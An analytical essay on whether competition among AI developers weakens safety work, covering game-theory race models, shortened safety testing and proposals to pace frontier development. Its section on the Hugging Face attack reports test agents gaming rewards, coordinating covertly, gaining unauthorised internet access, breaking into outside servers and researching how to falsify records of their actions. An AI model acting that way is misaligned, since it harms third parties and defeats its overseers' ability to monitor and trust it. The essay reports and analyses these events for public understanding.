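In a simplified example with invented numbers, the prize is 100, the cost of deploying is 20, the chance of ruin is 0.3 and the shared loss is 1,000. Deploying gives a 0.7 chance of winning 100, worth 70, minus an expected loss of 300 and the cost of 20, which comes to −250. Waiting while the rival is certain to deploy gives −300. Deploying is a terrible choice, but it is better than waiting by 50. If the loss is 10,000 instead, deploying gives −2,950 and waiting gives −3,000, so the difference is still 50.

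Tan calls the range of prizes at which a country deploys first, even though it expects to lose by doing so, the "suicide region". With a loss of 1,000, the region runs from a prize of about 29 to one of about 457. With a loss of 10,000, it extends to more than 4,300, so a worse catastrophe widens the range. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its enemy doesn't strike either, so the horror of nuclear war is a reason to wait.

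But the loss cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose neither country gains or loses anything if neither deploys. In the original example, waiting is then worth −300 times the chance that the rival deploys, so it is the better choice if that chance is below about 83 percent. With a loss of 10,000, waiting is better if the chance is below 98 percent. So a worse catastrophe deters a country that has even a little doubt that its rival will deploy.

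Tan's defence is that the race is already under way, so a rival's acceleration is the default. That is a reasonable description of 2026, but a rival that spends heavily on AI would not necessarily deploy a system with a 30 percent chance of ruining it. People who want to race also have a motive to overestimate how determined their rivals are.

Fear of catastrophe can even make a country race faster. Suppose it thinks that its own AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing ruin but that its rival's has a 40 percent chance. If ruin means a loss of 1,000, waiting now gives −400, and deploying is better by 150 instead of 50. If ruin means a loss of 10,000, deploying is better by 1,050. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. Among developers who each think they are the most careful, those who fear catastrophe most therefore have the strongest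 reason to hurry.

Coxon described roughly this attitude at Anthropic, and Tan attributes versions of it to Amodei, Musk and Altman. They can't all be right about being the most careful. The belief is also convenient for anyone who wants to build AGI, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a developer is racing reluctantly to prevent a catastrophe or is eager to compete and using safety as an excuse.

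Tan expects a limited AI disaster to do little to slow the race, because it would raise everyone's estimate of the loss without changing who gets the prize. The paper proposes remedies that change the payoffs. One would make anyone who deploys an uncertified AGI forfeit a large sum posted in advance, though Tan admits that nobody could post enough to match the losses from global ruin. Another is to share the prize. In the example, if the country that waited received about 36 percent of the prize, it would do as well as the one that deployed, so there would be no reason to go first.

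### More companies, less safety

In Tan's model, countries choose only whether to deploy. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how companies divide their resources between speed and safety, a choice they make every day. Putting more resources into speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the company down.

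They find that dividing the same total resources among more companies makes the industry more dangerous. Each company spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Dziuda says their results challenge the assumption that competition will produce better outcomes in AI, as it does in most industries by lowering prices and encouraging invention.

In the model, a company can also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, the race is so dangerous that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the companies race anyway. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the school of public policy where two of the three economists work, Dziuda said they do so "because other firms are racing." A company that left the industry would suffer from a catastrophe as much as one that stayed,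 so it might as well stay and hope to win.

If more companies make a race more dangerous, a company can make it somewhat safer by leaving. Presumably the added safety benefits the company too little to make up for losing its chance at the prize. But the rest of the world would benefit too, and a company that cared about the world as well as itself should count that benefit.

The same reasoning applies to people who found a new AI company because they don't trust the existing ones. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a third equally hostile team to a race between two ignorant ones raises the risk of disaster from 1/2 to 2/3 when µ is 1. The model gives all teams the same motives, so it can't represent a newcomer that is more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use a model that can, and they find that a government project designed to put safety before speed could help, partly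 because private companies would respond by being more cautious. The benefit depends on the newcomer staying cautious once it competes, which is easier for a public project than for a company that has to attract customers and investors.

More resources always bring AGI sooner, but according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, their effect on risk reverses at the critical number of companies. When there are few competitors, giving each more computing power can make the race safer, because they can devote more to safety as well as speed. A government that restricted chips without reducing the number of companies could therefore do harm or good, depending on how many there were.

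In the model, if a company could convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors would slow down too, and all of them could be better off. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may support industry-wide rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Even a purely selfish AI company would ask for regulation if it believed the race was dangerous, so the request need not be a ploy, as critics often assume, or a sign of conscience, as the company's defenders do.

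Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulates three companies during a *takeoff*, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, the takeoff takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a common rule sets the same research share for all of them, chosen only to serve their joint interest, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 4 percent.

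Each company races because it gets the full benefit of its own speed, including a better chance of leading the market, while its rivals bear part of the added danger. Spending more on safety at full speed helps much less than slowing down. Even if a regulator required every company to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, five times the share in Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54 percent. Slowing down alone also helps much less than a common rule, because the company's rivals slow only part of the way.

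By the same reasoning, Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will not slow the race. Six AI and chip companies signed this voluntary agreement in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but lets each develop as fast as it likes.

Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, then adjusted how strongly the companies respond to competition until the model reproduced the assumed pace. The 75 percent therefore should not be read as a forecast. The simulation is better evidence about comparisons, such as between a common rule and a lone company's restraint, than about how dangerous AI is.

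### When holding back is stable

Other economists have found conditions under which fear of catastrophe does restrain a race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first country to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, *c*.

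A country whose rival holds back can therefore gain (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating, at a cost of *c*. If, again for illustration, *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 20. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a small shared cost and a large one.

| Outcome for one country | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 30 |
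| Only its rival accelerates | 30 | −10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 10 |

When the shared cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 50, a country does better by holding back if its rival holds back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both equilibria, and both countries would prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a *coordination game*. The last column of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's matrix has the same structure.

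If a rival has already accelerated, a country does better by 20 in both columns by accelerating too, because it bears the shared cost either way. This is Tan's cancellation effect. Tan and the RAND economists therefore agree that accelerating is better when a rival is certain to race, but they disagree about whether countries should assume a rival will race. Tan argues that the RAND model describes the time before a race begins, when countries can still choose whether to cooperate.

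Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Countries can then agree to hold back, each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely in any one round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. It should therefore weaken as AGI approaches, because a country that cheats then has less future cooperation to lose. The threat also works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

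Abraham and colleagues make an important simplification by assuming that both countries view the danger the same way. Suppose instead that one government thinks the shared cost is 10 and the other thinks it is 50. The first will accelerate whatever the other does, and the second will accelerate too if it knows this. A single government or company that thinks the danger is a hoax can therefore draw everyone else into a race, including those who are sincerely afraid.

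Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government telling them to. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and two companies choose how fast to develop AI. There is no danger while the best AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

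If the danger is low compared with the profit from faster development, the companies always race. If it is high, perpetual racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain from a brief pause even if its rival never slowed down. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so a company might prefer that both slow down but still do better by racing if its rival races. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing expects to earn about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start.

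The result for high danger gives the sceptic a better argument than the original question did. If even selfish companies would pace themselves when the danger is very high, and executives think it is, why aren't their companies pacing themselves?

One answer is that "high" means high compared with the rewards, which may be enormous. Another is that they may have started too late. In the model, if safety research is already far behind, the leader keeps racing because waiting for it to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued exposure to danger. A third possibility is that the companies can't monitor each other well enough. Developers often use their best models internally before releasing them, and a rival that learns of a model only on its release may discover cheating late. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a cheat can build. At middling levels of danger, pacing lasts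 only if the delay is short.

Information makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model but makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because the players can do different things with it. Armstrong's teams choose once and can use information only to decide whether a gamble is worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to each other over time, so being visible lets a company show that it has slowed down, and lets its rival punish it if it hasn't. Their model seems closer to the real AI industry, where companies release new AI models every few months. But the industry could become more like Armstrong's model near the end of a race, when a company might expect its next move to be decisive.

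Companies that can see whether their rivals have stopped may still race if they don't trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company suspects its rival might be the kind that never stops, and learns only after a delay whether the rival has stopped. If trust is low enough, the companies race until disaster comes, even though each would have stopped if it had known the other would. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each company is tempted to keep going until it confirms that its rival has stopped.

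### Can competition make AI safer?

All these models assume that speed and safety draw on the same resources or time, but in ordinary markets they often don't. A car maker with a reputation for fatal crashes loses customers, so competition can lead it to spend more on brakes. AI companies might likewise compete to sell the model least likely to leak customers' data or delete their files.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews economic research on how competition and reputation affect companies' attention to safety. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in concluding that insurance would help, but much of the review covers other people's research on ordinary products. When products are close substitutes, companies can win customers from each other by being safer, and in theory may even spend more on safety than is worthwhile.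 Reputation can also keep companies careful when customers can't judge safety for themselves.

This works best for *product accidents*, which hurt the customer. Trout gives the example of an AI coding agent that introduces a bug into its buyer's system, causing widespread shutdowns. The buyer can complain, sue or choose another supplier. It works much less well when an accident hurts somebody else, as when a model escapes during testing and commits crimes against strangers. Hugging Face couldn't have protected itself from OpenAI's agents by choosing a different product.

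Even for product accidents, competition can reduce some kinds of safety spending. A company must often spend heavily on safety research before it sells anything. With more competitors, each company sells less, so it earns back less of that spending. Its rivals may also benefit from the results for free. More competition can also weaken the effect of reputation, according to the studies Trout cites.

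A catastrophe adds a further problem, since a company can't lose more than it owns. If an accident would cost the public a trillion dollars and the company is worth a hundred billion, the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, unless insurance or regulation changes that. Lawyers call a company that can't pay for the harm it causes *judgment-proof*. Trout finds insurance most promising for these large accidents that hurt third parties, but expects governments would have to require it.

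The argument from sales is therefore a good reason to expect AI products to become more reliable in everyday use, but a weak reason to expect less danger from a model that behaves well for paying customers and fails catastrophically once. A company could compete honestly and successfully on everyday reliability while neglecting the risk of catastrophic failure, and its customers might never notice.

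### Reading belief from behaviour

The sceptic's inference holds only if developers who believe the warnings would act differently from those who don't, and in many of these models they act the same way. A developer who thinks catastrophe is impossible will race for the prize, and one who is terrified of it may race too if they expect a rival to build AGI anyway. The fact that Anthropic and OpenAI keep training models is therefore poor evidence that their leaders are lying, and equally poor evidence that they are sincere, because an executive who didn't believe the warnings could also claim that a rival would build AGI anyway.

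Whether the excuse holds in a particular case depends on numbers that nobody has measured. In the simplified version of Tan's race, a country should deploy if it thinks its rival is 90 percent likely to do so, but wait if it thinks the chance is 75 percent. No intelligence agency could reliably tell those two situations apart. The models also can't be used to estimate the chance of ruin or the value of coming first, though the results of some are quite sensitive to both. Gan found that with a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no degree of rivalry would make companies choose the pace assumed in the simulation.

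The models also treat each company as a single rational player with a short list of options, whereas the people inside it can argue, resign or call for a law. A race can explain why a company won't slow down alone, but it less easily explains why a company that feared catastrophe would oppose a rule that slowed it and all its rivals equally, or neglect a precaution that would hardly delay it.

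## Has competition weakened safety work at AI companies?

Several things AI companies have done since 2025 fit the race models' prediction that rivals will skimp on safety. But a company that cuts its testing time may have learned to test faster, or may be careless for reasons unrelated to rivals. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without Google and Anthropic, but outsiders can check whether insiders blame competition, whether companies write competition into their rules, and whether companies under similar pressure behave alike.

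### From months to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

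Eight people familiar with the tests told the newspaper that testing had become shorter and less thorough. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) links the change to OpenAI's race to release updated models and keep its competitive edge.

OpenAI didn't deny that its tests had become shorter. It attributed this to efficiencies such as automated testing and said it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks, according to the *Financial Times* text that Goldbach (2025) reproduces. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had struck "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

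Automation can account for faster tests but hardly for missing ones. One way to find out how dangerous a model could become is to *fine-tune* it, or train it further on specialised material such as biology, and then test what it can do. The Decoder points out that in its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI mentioned such a result only for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also ran some tests on unfinished versions of its models. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said those versions were nearly identical to the ones it released.

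These tests need outside experts, special data and computing power, so a company could be tempted to skip them to save money even if it had no rivals. Six months may also be too long a baseline, because GPT-4 was a large step beyond its predecessor, and a model that differs little from the last one may need less testing. OpenAI's own reply establishes that testing time fell. The evidence that competition was the reason comes from insiders, who were in a good position to know but whom the newspaper did not name.

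### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Days later, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It described this as a way to respond to changes at the frontier and set four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

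The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it sounds. Once one company has released a model that can help someone make a weapon, a second model may add little danger, because that person can already get help. A third company could then reason the same way. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective prevents it from lowering its safeguards to its rival's level, but the least careful company could still lead all the others to weaken theirs.

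A similar clause in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's equivalent rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without comparable ones. Both companies' clauses explicitly allow weaker safeguards in response to competition, which is evidence that the companies expected competitive pressure, but not that they gave in to it. OpenAI's April 2025 update also weakened one requirement regardless of what rivals did. According to Fortune (2025), tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy went from mandatory to a voluntary consideration.

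Google DeepMind faced many of the same rivals and made its rules more detailed. In September 2025 it defined more precisely which capabilities call for the strictest precautions and described its risk assessments more fully, and in April 2026 it added another set of capability levels to track (Google DeepMind, 2025). This suggests that competition doesn't force every company to loosen its rules, though a more detailed policy doesn't prove that anybody tests more carefully.

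Anthropic has a reputation for caution, partly because it pioneered voluntary safety commitments. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online companion to a book arguing against building superintelligence, complains that Anthropic changes these commitments at the last minute when it can't meet them. A company might do that because of competition or because it had promised too much.

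Anthropic gives competition as its reason for not pausing AI development alone. In a report that Fudan University summarises, it argued that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. It therefore wants leading laboratories in several countries to pause together, if at all, and to be able to verify that the others have stopped.

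### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of how well several OpenAI models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of very hard security problems, some of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed during the attack were among those 198.

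OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. Agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat, found one another, and set up a message board on a shared system. In less than a week about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

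Within hours they had found a way to produce the answers without solving the problems. But they had read a paper about the test and believed the scoring system would also check how they got each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI hadn't included the check in its version of the test, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test data to a public page. They also broke into an application on another company's cloud service and took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI reports that this did not affect its customers' data or its products.

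Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that message as authorisation. METR also found agents researching how to falsify records of their actions, though the falsifications it saw were small.

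OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using an earlier message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared system. Security staff wiped the message board while repairing the system, but the people leading the response didn't know what the board was or why it mattered. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built another board. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents four days later.

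### Did racing cause it?

OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour to four tendencies: cheating to earn rewards, refusing to give up on impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from each other. During one training run for the main model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and training reinforced this behaviour. A company with no competitors could make the same mistake, because nobody yet knows how to reward success without sometimes rewarding cheating.

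Haste is a better explanation for the missing precautions. OpenAI was already monitoring its agents' written reasoning on many training runs, but did not do so on these tests. It estimates that the current version of its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In later experiments, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them when they ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT.

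OpenAI had a legitimate reason to remove some of the restrictions, since it was testing what its models could do without them. That doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the agents, because a company can monitor an agent without restricting it. Competition may be the reason, since monitoring uses a lot of computing power that a company in a race would rather spend on building better models. Or OpenAI may simply have overlooked it, as large organisations often do with precautions for work that seems safe. OpenAI's account is compatible with either explanation, and so is its decision to restart the tests within days of the July crash.

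METR could not settle the matter. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs, according to a summary by the Redwood researcher (Greenblatt, 2026). METR has since said that a proper investigation of causes would require investigators to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, The Decoder reports. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

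Most of that would explain why the agents misbehaved rather than why OpenAI wasn't watching them. To learn whether competition was to blame, somebody would have to ask who decided to leave the monitor off and restart the tests, and whether a deadline influenced those decisions. No outside investigator has reported doing so.

Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was uniquely careless, but it doesn't show that competition was responsible. The companies also share training methods, which could have caused the incidents instead.

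### OpenAI stops, then restarts

Tan's model predicts that a limited AI disaster will do little to slow a race, but OpenAI did slow down after this attack, at least for a while. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for reward, on the newest models it planned to release. It also moved staff to security and alignment, and it now requires monitoring whenever models as capable as those in the attack use tools in training or testing. Staff should stop the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

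On 26 August OpenAI reported that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold and that the work had caused significant costs and delays. Thirteen days later it announced that it had begun training a much more powerful model. The two statements may be about different stages of training, but they show that a pause in one stage reveals little about a company's overall speed.

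Anthropic also temporarily changed its pace after the incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" because each company was making its own decisions as it went along. He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, the attack and recursive self-improvement. He fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants every frontier AI company to act as though the incident had been its own. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI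 well and what can go wrong.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order.

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside *embedded evaluators* lasting access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
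2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some kinds of agreement would be legally difficult without the government's support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an arrangement with authoritarian ones, although it will be hard to verify that everybody complies.

The evaluators matter most for the race because they could assure rivals that a company had slowed down. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else and has since begun working with them.

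METR's six days at OpenAI, a much shorter arrangement, show how a host company can limit an evaluator. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR had so much material that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

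METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editing and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Longer access would help with the shortage of time, but a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave. Amodei wants the law to require access, which would remove that problem if the evaluators' funding and appointments were also independent of the companies.

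### Six weeks or three days?

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He announced that Anthropic had already delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The extra time was mainly for improving the model's alignment and protecting it from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

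Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days to limit recursive self-improvement.

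Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues while pretraining is delayed, so most of the progress that would have been made in those six weeks still happens.

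The 14-day wait could have the larger effect, even though it sounds smaller, because it applies to every new frontier model and the delays add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence (ASI). The estimates assume the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress.

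| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed once by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | No estimate |
| 14-day wait after each new frontier model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| Longer wait after each new frontier model | With 60–90 days, about 2 months later and 3.5–5 months later | With 60 days, 126 days later |

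Even the longer wait falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Researchers would spend the wait working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

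These forecasts model a process that nobody has seen to the end, so the exact number of days means little. Lifland also estimated only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal or better aligned, the delay could be far more valuable than the three-day estimate suggests, but it gave the rest of the world almost no extra time.

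The delay could also have set Anthropic back very little. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, one commenter wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, somebody at Anthropic would probably expose it. A third thought safety problems at OpenAI had slowed that company by a similar amount, in which case Anthropic lost less ground to OpenAI than six weeks suggests. Embedded evaluators could help check such suspicions.

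### Can rivals pull each other upwards?

Amodei defends staying in the race by arguing that competition can also improve safety work, which he calls a "race to the top". When somebody accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

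This is his own account of a strategy that justifies his company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want Anthropic to hire them. But the mechanism is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. It would help most with practices that candidates can see, such as publishing a policy, and less with hidden ones, such as switching on a monitor for an internal test.

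Amodei admits the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Since he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, he doesn't think the improvement in safety justifies the faster race.

Anthropic's restraint in November can be reconciled with competitive pressure. Karpf had already described the company as beating OpenAI at its own game, and a leader can take precautions that would leave a trailing company unable to catch up. OpenAI paused after its own models attacked another company, when carrying on as before would have been hard to defend. The two pauses show that competition leaves companies some freedom to be careful, but not that a company would use that freedom if it were behind and had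 not just had an accident.

### How much of this is competition?

The best evidence that competition affects safety work comes from people inside the companies. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described intense pressure not to slow down alone, some of OpenAI's testers complained about rushed work, and OpenAI wrote a rule for what it might do if a rival behaved badly. Amodei calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real", even though that is embarrassing for the head of a leading company to admit. These people could be mistaken about their employers' motives, but they describe similar pressure at different companies.

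Departures of safety staff are weaker evidence. Jan Leike and Miles Brundage left senior safety positions at OpenAI in 2024, and Heidecke, who had defended the shorter tests, is leaving too, according to Gizmodo. Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over safety and complained that products were taking priority over it, according to Windows Central. But a company without rivals might also favour its products, and senior people leave for many reasons.

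Outsiders mostly see companies' policies and promises, not how much each company spends on safety or whether that amount rises or falls when a rival catches up. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between making models more capable, serving customers and other research, including safety, and that an independent auditor check the figures. A few years of these figures could show whether safety's share shrinks after a rival releases a better model.

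For now, the evidence is fairly strong that competition limits how long a company will wait on its own, because Anthropic gives that reason itself and even its celebrated delay lasted only weeks. There is moderate evidence that competition has made safety testing shorter or less thorough. OpenAI confirms the shorter times but disputes the reason. The evidence that competition contributed to the attack on Hugging Face is weak, because OpenAI could have made the same mistakes without a rival, though it might then have had less reason to hurry back to testing after the crash in July.

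## How could a warning of extinction work as marketing?

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a definition Seymour quotes in Jacobin. Such a critic accepts a seller's exaggerated account of what a technology can do but calls the technology terrible instead of wonderful. The public then hears that the product works from both its supporters and people who appear hostile to it.

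*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper about AI tools that can't do what their makers promise, gives an example of a warning that could help a product's makers. In 2021 Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to accurately spot dissidents in public places. But people don't all express emotions in the same way, so the software can't reliably read them. Merkley's worry might lead Congress to ban the software at protests while employers keep using it to judge job applicants. The software's makers could also point out that a senator thought it worked.

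Social media provides a precedent. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* recalls the journalist Joseph Bernstein's point that alarm about online disinformation helped Facebook sell advertising. An advertiser who believed that a consultancy could swing a presidential election with Facebook's data might expect the same data to help sell shoes.

In both examples, outsiders raised the alarm and the company gained by accident. In AI, some of the loudest warnings come from the people who build the product, so critics suspect that the gain is intended.

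### Selling to customers

A business can't easily judge how capable an AI system is before using it, and it discounts the seller's praise because every seller praises its product. A warning is more believable because it seems to go against the seller's interest. A system that was dangerous in the way Coxon and Hubinger fear would have to be extremely good at planning, persuading people and breaking into computers, so a customer who believes the warning also believes that the technology is extraordinarily capable. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails", writes Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026).

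Fear of falling behind competitors adds to the effect. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark in 2023 that doomsaying gives people a more immediate fear than extinction, that of being left behind if they don't use AI in their business, agency or classroom. The journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in Techdirt, thought OpenAI needn't worry about scaring off customers when it was selling "fearsome power".

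The inference from danger to usefulness is weak in general, since a virus could end civilisation without being able to do office work. It is stronger for AI, because the abilities that would make AI dangerous are mostly ones that customers want. But customers also want a system that follows instructions, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence could worry a bank that is about to give the company's agents access to its accounts. The bank might not mind, because it is buying today's model, and a warning about a future model can make the present one sound impressive without making it sound unsafe.

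The industry's paid advertising is quite different from these warnings. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Other advertisements show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If fear of extinction persuaded households to subscribe, companies would probably use it in their television commercials. Their use of everyday scenes instead suggests that they don't think it does, though this is weak evidence about what persuades a large business or an investor.

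### Selling to investors

AI companies spend enormous sums before anyone knows whether their business model will work, so their value depends heavily on what investors think AI will become. Investors might justify the highest company valuations in history if they expect the most powerful technology in history, rather than somewhat better office software, and a technology that could kill everyone sounds that powerful. Serazio asks what else all that capital would be paying for. Calo, in Undark, thought governments might reason similarly and conclude that they couldn't let China get ahead through too little American investment or too much regulation.

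An investor who fully believes the warning, and cares only about money, could still buy shares. Extinction would wipe out the investment, but it would wipe out all their other savings too, and one person's refusal to buy would hardly make extinction less likely. The loss therefore cancels out when they compare buying with not buying, as in Tan's model of a race.

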